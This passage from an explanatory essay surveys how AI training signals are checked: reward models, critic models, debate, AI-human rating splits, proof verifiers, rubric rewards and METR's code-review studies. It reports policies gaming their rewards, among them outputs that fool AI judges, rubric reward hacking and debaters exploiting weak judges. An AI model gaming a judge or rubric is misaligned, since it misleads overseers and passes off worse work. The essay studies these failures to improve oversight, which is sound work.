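Another option is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several judges. As with pooled ratings, this helps only where the judges don't share a weakness, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. One of the mathematics judges accepted a particular empty output on about 85% of problems, while another accepted it on fewer than 1%, so requiring both to agree would have blocked it on nearly all problems. But the outputs that deceived gpt-oss-120b also deceived GPT-4.1, from the same company. Liu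 and colleagues recommend ensembles among other defenses, while Baldo and colleagues doubt that any combination of reward models can be free of exploits.

Developers can also collect fresh ratings of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues derived what this might achieve if the policy covers the same distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

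R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the gain at a distance of 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. The researchers didn't run this experiment, and the formula assumes that each new reward model is as good a guide as the one before. New quick ratings can correct a reward model only where it disagrees with quick raters, and in the trap pairs those raters would favor the worse answer again. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had discovered, over-optimization still occurred.

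Their own method instead corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and looks for suspicious patterns that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one pattern at a time to a list, and an AI judge then takes half a point off an output's reward for each listed pattern the output contains. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 in counseling and 60.5 in writing, compared with 3.37 and 54.8 without them. Both were also higher than the best scores reached at any point without the penalties.

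That is an improvement, though scores still fell slightly from their peaks of 3.92 and 62.1. The method depends on a language model noticing that something is wrong. It can notice a repeated opening or a stock theme, which stand out across 32 outputs. A false claim in a fluent answer may not stand out, and outputs that deceive AI judges might deceive this model too.

Careful human checks during training would catch more. At each of ten points in training, a developer could have experts compare 100 of the policy's latest answers with the starting model's. At an hour per comparison and $85 an hour, that would cost $85,000. Each check would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to notice a large fall in quality but not to find the exact peak. Reading a single output like those that fooled gpt-oss-120b would probably have been enough to spot the problem.

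## Helping raters judge better in the same time

Expert checks can reveal that training has gone wrong, but a reward model needs tens of thousands of ratings, and most will come from people with a few minutes for each. Developers have therefore tried giving these raters AI help, to bring their ratings closer to the verdicts careful deliberation would produce. A model can criticize the answer for the rater, two models can argue for opposite verdicts, or an AI judge can decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people.

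### Critiques of the answer

A critic model reads a question and an answer, then writes comments that each describe a flaw. The rater checks the comments, discards the bad ones, looks for anything the model missed, and rates the answer. This should help because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had labelers look for flaws in summaries of long texts. Other labelers had planted flaws in some of the summaries. In one, soldiers come for a girl's mother, but in the story they come for her father. Labelers found 27% of the planted flaws on their own and 45% when they could see up to eight critiques from a model. They took about as long either way, roughly six minutes per summary in an earlier trial.

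The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' criticisms. So the assisted labelers weren't accepting everything the model wrote. But they made more criticisms in total, and the figures imply about 0.4 invalid ones per summary, up from 0.2 without help.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried using model critiques to help labelers with the pairwise comparisons that RLHF normally uses. The critiques made labelers faster, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from noise. The team measured accuracy against the combined verdict of five unassisted people, so a labeler who used a critique to catch an error that most people miss would have been marked wrong.

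In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should find. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic by RLHF.

ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open only the files in a folder called "safedir", and the program checked whether a file's location began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that another folder whose name began with "safedir" would also pass the check. A hurried rater could easily miss this, because the program works in every ordinary test.

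CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. More time evidently wasn't enough, and McAleese and colleagues noticed that some contractors didn't know the programming libraries involved. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those without help. They also reported more trivial or imaginary bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT did alone.

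The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater read its critique, and in 24% of these cases the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. This suggests that quick ratings contain many errors a critic could expose. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some second raters may have believed a false criticism.

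### Arguments for both sides

In a debate, two models defend different answers for a few rounds, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a side. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can attack it. They often compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer whether or not that answer is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier experiments on debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters see a text hidden from the judge. Debates between stronger models then helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no extra information, judges who read debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered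 directly. Debate may therefore suit a rater who has no time to read a long source, since the debaters can quote the relevant parts. There is less reason to expect it to help a rater who has all the facts but reasons badly about them.

In their own experiment, Carro and colleagues asked people about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

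The judges who read debates began below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. The percentages imply that about 90 people read debates and about 80 had a single adviser, so chance could explain the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight on the confident ones, brought accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

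*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among participants with mainstream beliefs, one-sided help from a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

The benefit is less reliable when the judge is an AI instead of a human. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

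### Leaving the easy cases to an AI judge

The third method reduces the number of cases people have to rate. An AI judge assesses each case many times, and the share of its verdicts that agree serves as a measure of its confidence. The majority verdict stands if that share is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, people decide the case.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini answers. Crowd workers rated about 25 sentences an hour for factual accuracy. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. On 280 sentences, at most 62% of its verdicts agreed, so people judged those instead. The team then compared the results with labels from high-quality human raters.

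| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Majority of unassisted people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unassisted people on the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with people who saw its search results and quotations on the doubtful sentences | 91.3% |

Every form of help that Jain and colleagues tried slowed people down on each sentence. But people had to rate only 15% of the sentences, so total human time would still fall by about 70% if help doubled the time per sentence.

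The last improvement may come more from practice than from help, because the assisted group included people who had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round with experienced raters, dividing the sentences gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with it. The team also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it reported results for, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

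A bigger limitation is that people never see the AI rater's confident mistakes. The published figures imply about 125 of these, more than half of its errors. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) extended the test to subjects such as graduate-level science, reading comprehension and detecting deception. The AI model, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of items alone, and accuracy was 69.3% when people judged some of the items instead. The study was too small to show that a difference of this size was real. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The model's confidence was a poor predictor of which items these were, and on the deception tasks it didn't predict them at all.

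Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the items on which the model's confidence was lowest. Breaking a question into smaller parts raised accuracy by 25 points in reading comprehension but did not raise it in detecting deception. For conversations about gardening, for instance, the model generated questions about gardening and none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

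### When everyone makes the assistant's mistakes

The main objection to AI assistance is that raters who rely on the same assistant share its mistakes, and averaging can't remove them, as when annotators copy from a chatbot. Help can therefore improve the individual ratings but make the judge trained on them worse. Suppose each rater working alone has a 70% chance of being right on every case, and their errors are independent. Pooling enough ratings then almost always gives the right verdict. If the raters all follow an assistant that is right on 85% of cases, each rater improves by 15 points, but the accuracy of the pooled verdict falls from nearly 100% to 85%.

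Something like this happened in the Google DeepMind experiment. On doubtful sentences that the AI rater got wrong, unassisted people were right 61.5% of the time. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, the published averages imply that they were right only about 45% of the time. Researchers call this over-reliance. Jain and colleagues had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, and in a separate trial they offered a bonus that doubled the pay of accurate raters, but neither measure prevented over-reliance.

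One response is to show raters evidence without a verdict. When raters saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and was 64.0% instead of 61.5% where it was wrong. This was the only version of the assistance that improved accuracy where the AI was right without reducing it where the AI was wrong. Once raters had more practice, however, it no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

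Showing arguments for both verdicts also avoided over-reliance, but these raters did no better than unassisted ones (64.9% versus 67.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). They had by far the most text to read, and some may have ignored it. The arguments were a weak form of debate because there was only one round, so neither side could answer the other.

Another reply is that people can catch an assistant's mistakes if the task is clear enough. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied cases that a court can decide against a defendant who never responded. With AI help, people checked the legal requirements faster and more accurately. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. Reviewers with a list of legal requirements know what to look for, unlike raters who are only asked to pick the better answer.

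Mistakes of omission are harder to catch. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) examined how often people accepted an AI system's errors on medical images. The rate was 15.6% under the original labels, but 7.8% when the researchers kept only unambiguous images and used an independent radiologist standard. In all the accepted errors that remained, the AI had missed a real abnormality and the person agreed with it. Some of these people might have missed it without the AI too. But a critic that lists flaws has the same weakness, because raters get no warning about the flaws it overlooks, and a policy trained on their ratings would be rewarded for those flaws.

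McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. The best test would be to train one policy on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, then have experts compare the two policies' answers. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy.

Experiments with AI feedback offer some indirect evidence. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a weaker AI judge, which improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

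### How much of the distance help has closed

Most of these tasks had a known answer, which can stand in for the deliberate verdict. The share of unassisted errors that disappeared with help then roughly measures progress.

| Task | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | Critiques | 27% | 45% | 25% |
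| Checking doubtful sentences (Jain and colleagues) | Search results and quotations | 67.3% | 73.3% | 18% |
| Answering questions the AI was unsure about (Xu and colleagues) | The AI's two likeliest answers | 28.4% | 38.3% | 14% |
| Judging claims about little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |
| Judging claims about COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 19% |

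Help removed about a seventh to just over a quarter of the errors. In the debate experiments, the figures without help come from answers people gave before reading anything, so some of the gain could come from spending longer on the question. The gain in Xu and colleagues' experiment came mainly from items where the AI had the right answer. Only the summary experiment shows clearly better judgments in about the same time.

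Fact-checking comes closest to the deliberate verdict if we include the AI rater's own decisions. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 91.3%, which removed 55% of the errors, but two-thirds of that improvement came from letting the AI rater replace people altogether.

Reward models usually learn from people choosing the better of two ordinary answers, but the table does not include that task. In the early trial by Saunders and colleagues, model critiques saved people time on it but did not clearly make them more accurate.

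## Do checkable rewards reach hard-to-measure work?

Besides helping raters, developers can get a better training signal by replacing ratings with checks, and the third position expects them to do this for more and more kinds of work. They have already extended checks from answer keys and unit tests to proofs, which a trained model can grade, and to open-ended answers, which an AI judge can score against a rubric.

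### From answer keys to proofs

An answer key can check only a solution's final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) point out that a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky mistakes, and that many problems ask for a proof, which has no final number to check.

The team, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore trained a verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs of competition problems. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier read each proof, listed its flaws and predicted the score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was

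1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could still earn the full reward for giving a bad proof the right score, even if the flaws it listed didn't exist. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. Including the meta-verifier's score in the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. Those quality figures also came from the meta-verifier, so some of the gain may come from the verifier adapting to it.

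The team then trained a policy to write proofs, with the verifier as its reward model. The policy had to grade its own proof as well:

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-assessment

The policy received no reward for a worthless proof that it rated as perfect, but 0.24 if it rated the proof as worthless and correctly explained why. It received 1 for a rigorous proof with an accurate self-assessment.

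As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. At first the verifier listed possible flaws for people to review. Later the team automated the labeling. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the flaws it reported. A proof got full marks only if no analysis found a real flaw. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced human ones, and the team says they agreed well with experts' judgments.

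If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of 64 analyses will catch it 99.9% of the time. As with pooled ratings, though, repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier always misses.

Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. These results took a great deal of computing, with up to 16 rounds of revision and 64 analyses of each proof. Training a policy with a judge that had learned from careful expert verdicts thus led to proofs that experts accepted. This strongly supports the premise that checking is easier than producing, at least for competition problems, but the judge had never depended on quick ratings.

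Research mathematics is harder to check. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review." Formal proofs, written in a language such as Lean, can avoid this difficulty because they are detailed enough for a computer to check every step. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing open problems. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in AI mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

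This widens the range of work that a machine can check. Lean rejects a false proof however fluently it is written, so a policy trained against Lean has far less to exploit than one trained against an AI judge. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Willison (2026) also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. This leaves the method's success rate unknown but doesn't cast doubt on the ten proofs.

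### A medical rubric, item by item

Medical advice has no equivalent of Lean, so developers use rubrics instead. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI judge decide which criteria an answer met. One version of their reward was the weighted share of those criteria:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. An answer key is a rubric with one criterion.

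One question in their dataset gives blood test results for a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the total deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

The table applies the rubric to three invented answers. The "recital" works through the calculation, recommends 150 units, explains why and repeats all the test results. The "short answer" gives the same dose, calculation and reason, and adds that doctors should look for the cause and repeat the blood tests. The "overdose" recommends all 780 units but repeats the test results, calls the condition severe and mentions the risks of rapid correction.

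| Criterion | Weight | Recital | Short answer | Overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Says the deficit is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
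| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Doesn't ignore the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of 5.3 points | | 100% | 81% | 55% |

The rubric scores both safe answers well above the dangerous one, and it would catch a wrong dose in a confident-sounding answer, which a hurried rater might miss. But it has no criterion for finding the cause or monitoring the patient, so the short answer loses points for not repeating numbers and gains none for its most useful advice. A careful doctor would reject an answer that recommends five times the right dose, but the rubric gives it more than half marks because a weighted average lets several minor strengths make up for one serious mistake.

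A rubric can record an expert's slow judgment, but GPT-4o generated this one from the reference answer. This can go wrong, as it did with another rubric in the collection, for a chemistry question about "immulcifiers", probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". One important criterion is that the answer explains how immulcifiers work. A chemist would have corrected the question, but a policy would earn points for explaining something that doesn't exist.

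HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI systems in health conversations, comes closer to recording expert judgment. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it and that it covers 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model in several ways on part of HealthBench and tested the resulting versions on 1,000 of its other questions.

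| What the AI judge used to set the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Its own rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, made from reference answers | 35.9% |

Specific criteria clearly helped, but showing the judge a reference answer alone produced most of the same gain over a plain rating. This suggests that the expert knowledge mattered more than the checklist format. Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics an AI wrote from reference answers. However, HealthBench scores answers by rubric, so a policy that has learned to satisfy rubrics has an advantage on it whether or not its advice is better. The survey also reports that frontier models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a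 third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

### What happens when a policy trains on rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics. They looked for cases where the judge gave an answer credit for a criterion it didn't meet, and cases where an answer met the criteria but was still bad.

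To detect mistaken credit, they had three leading AI models from different companies apply the same rubrics. At each stage, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three models rejected. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so some of the progress they measured may be mistaken credit.

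The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. In about a third of the mistakes, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might credit the overdose answer for showing the calculation and overlook the missing adjustment, which would raise the answer's score from 55% to 68%. In other mistakes, the judge inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted something on the same general topic.

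A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. The three models compared the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. They chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

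Most of the rubrics' criteria reward an answer for containing something, and in a sample of 500 prompts these criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that penalized unwanted content. The physicians who wrote HealthBench also favored the first kind, by 76.1% to 22.5%. An expert can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. As training went on, the policy's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

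The three judges were AI models, so their verdicts don't show that patients or doctors would prefer the original model. The judges may be too harsh on long answers, as some newer reward models are. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setup only once, and they present the link with one-sided rubrics as a correlation. But the same judges reversed their preference when they compared answers without the rubric, which is hard to explain if the rubric captured their standard for a good answer.

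*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found over-optimization in policies trained on rubrics. It remedies this by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't learn a template that satisfies them all. That may discourage tricks such as opening every answer with a summary, but it can't reward advice that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

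The premise that people can break hard judgments into checks therefore holds up better for grading answers than for training models. A checklist may capture most of the differences in quality among ordinary answers but much less of the differences among answers written to satisfy it.

### When code passes its tests but not review

Programmers have relied on automatic tests for decades, so software is a good place to compare such tests with careful human review. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, ran two such comparisons. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged.

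All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't fully work. METR estimated that each would take about 26 minutes to fix. People had originally taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks, so the passing code was still useful.

Some of these faults would be easy to add to the automatic check, since software can already check formatting and measure how much of a program its tests cover. It is harder to test automatically whether documentation is clear or whether the next programmer will be able to change the code safely.

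The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used better reviewers. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing where they came from. The patches were for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

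Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The tests were much less likely to reject good work. In a small check of failed patches covering 27 problems, maintainers found a valid patch for only one.

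METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now several generations old. The result also comes from a single benchmark, which OpenAI has stopped using because it was "increasingly contaminated" (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), meaning that models may have seen some of the problems during training.

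The reviews are still evidence against the simplest version of the premise about checks. Good programmers had plenty of time to write these tests, but the tests left out much of what maintainers cared about. The 68% figure complicates this a little, because it shows that careful reviewers also disagree with one another.

### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

The third position holds only if training on checkable work also improves other work. Even within mathematics, this doesn't happen automatically. Shao and colleagues say that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. When they asked a proof-writing model to check its own work in the same response, it tended to mark the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found mistakes. They had to train proof checking directly.

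*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that used verifiable rewards to train a model on problems with definite answers and rubrics to train it on open-ended questions. Using both worked better than using either alone. If skill had carried over completely from the checkable problems to the open-ended ones, the rubrics should have added little.

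Evidence from programming is mixed. In METR's first comparison, code that passed the tests had poor documentation and formatting about as often as code that failed, though only four submissions passed, which is a very small sample. In the second, the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. So checkable and uncheckable qualities can improve together. The study can't show whether training on tests caused this, because developers also train these models on human ratings and much else.

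Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested research judgment by taking the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and giving each to an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

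The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the original authors. But the agents abandoned good ideas after small, weak experiments and settled on unambitious negative results. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures.

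AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats instead of changing direction, partly because the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones. The agents also gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

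This could support the third position. If AI reviewers can recognize bad research better than AI agents can avoid it, developers could use the reviews as a reward. Kirgis and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Someone would have to give the same reviewers some good papers in disguise to find out whether they can tell good research from bad.

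The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favored their own approach to the question, and two papers are a tiny sample. But their verdicts are about as carefully considered as any in this debate. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so an ordinary conference review would have been a much noisier test.

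Each deliberate verdict took an expert days to reach, after an agent had spent six days on the work. The premise that checking is easier than producing holds up well for proofs but badly for open-ended research, where checking may be only slightly easier and AI is making production easier.

None of these studies isolates the effect of verifiable rewards, and they cover proofs, code and research rather than everyday writing or advice. Their results suggest partial transfer at best. Models have become very good at the parts of research a computer can check, but their judgment about what is worth doing has lagged behind.

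### Does the rest of the work keep up?

A model that improves at everything can still widen the gap between what AI produces and what people can assess. METR's second study has weak evidence on whether that gap is growing. Over successive models, scores from maintainers rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from the automatic tests. The difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrinks to about four points, well within the range of chance, when METR includes only models that were the best of their time.

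*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses far more data. It compares the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before and after they adopted AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to a project) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The effect on software releases was far smaller.

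The researchers explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose AI work A and human work H matter equally, and both start at 1. A standard formula for output with this elasticity is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI work (A) rises by 180% to 2.8 and human work (H) stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by no more than 26%. If A rose to 2.8 and human work also became twice as productive, output would rise by 127%. The calculation assumes equal weights, but it shows how a huge increase in code can lead to a modest increase in finished software.

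This fits the prediction that machine learning speeds up measurable work more than other work. It doesn't show that checking is the bottleneck, because people also have to decide what to build, agree on it with colleagues and support it afterward. Commits are also a crude measure, since a programmer can split the same work into more of them.

Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. People have limited time for apps, so better apps might have replaced worse ones. Even so, if the extra code had met many needs that older software didn't, total usage would probably have risen at least a little.
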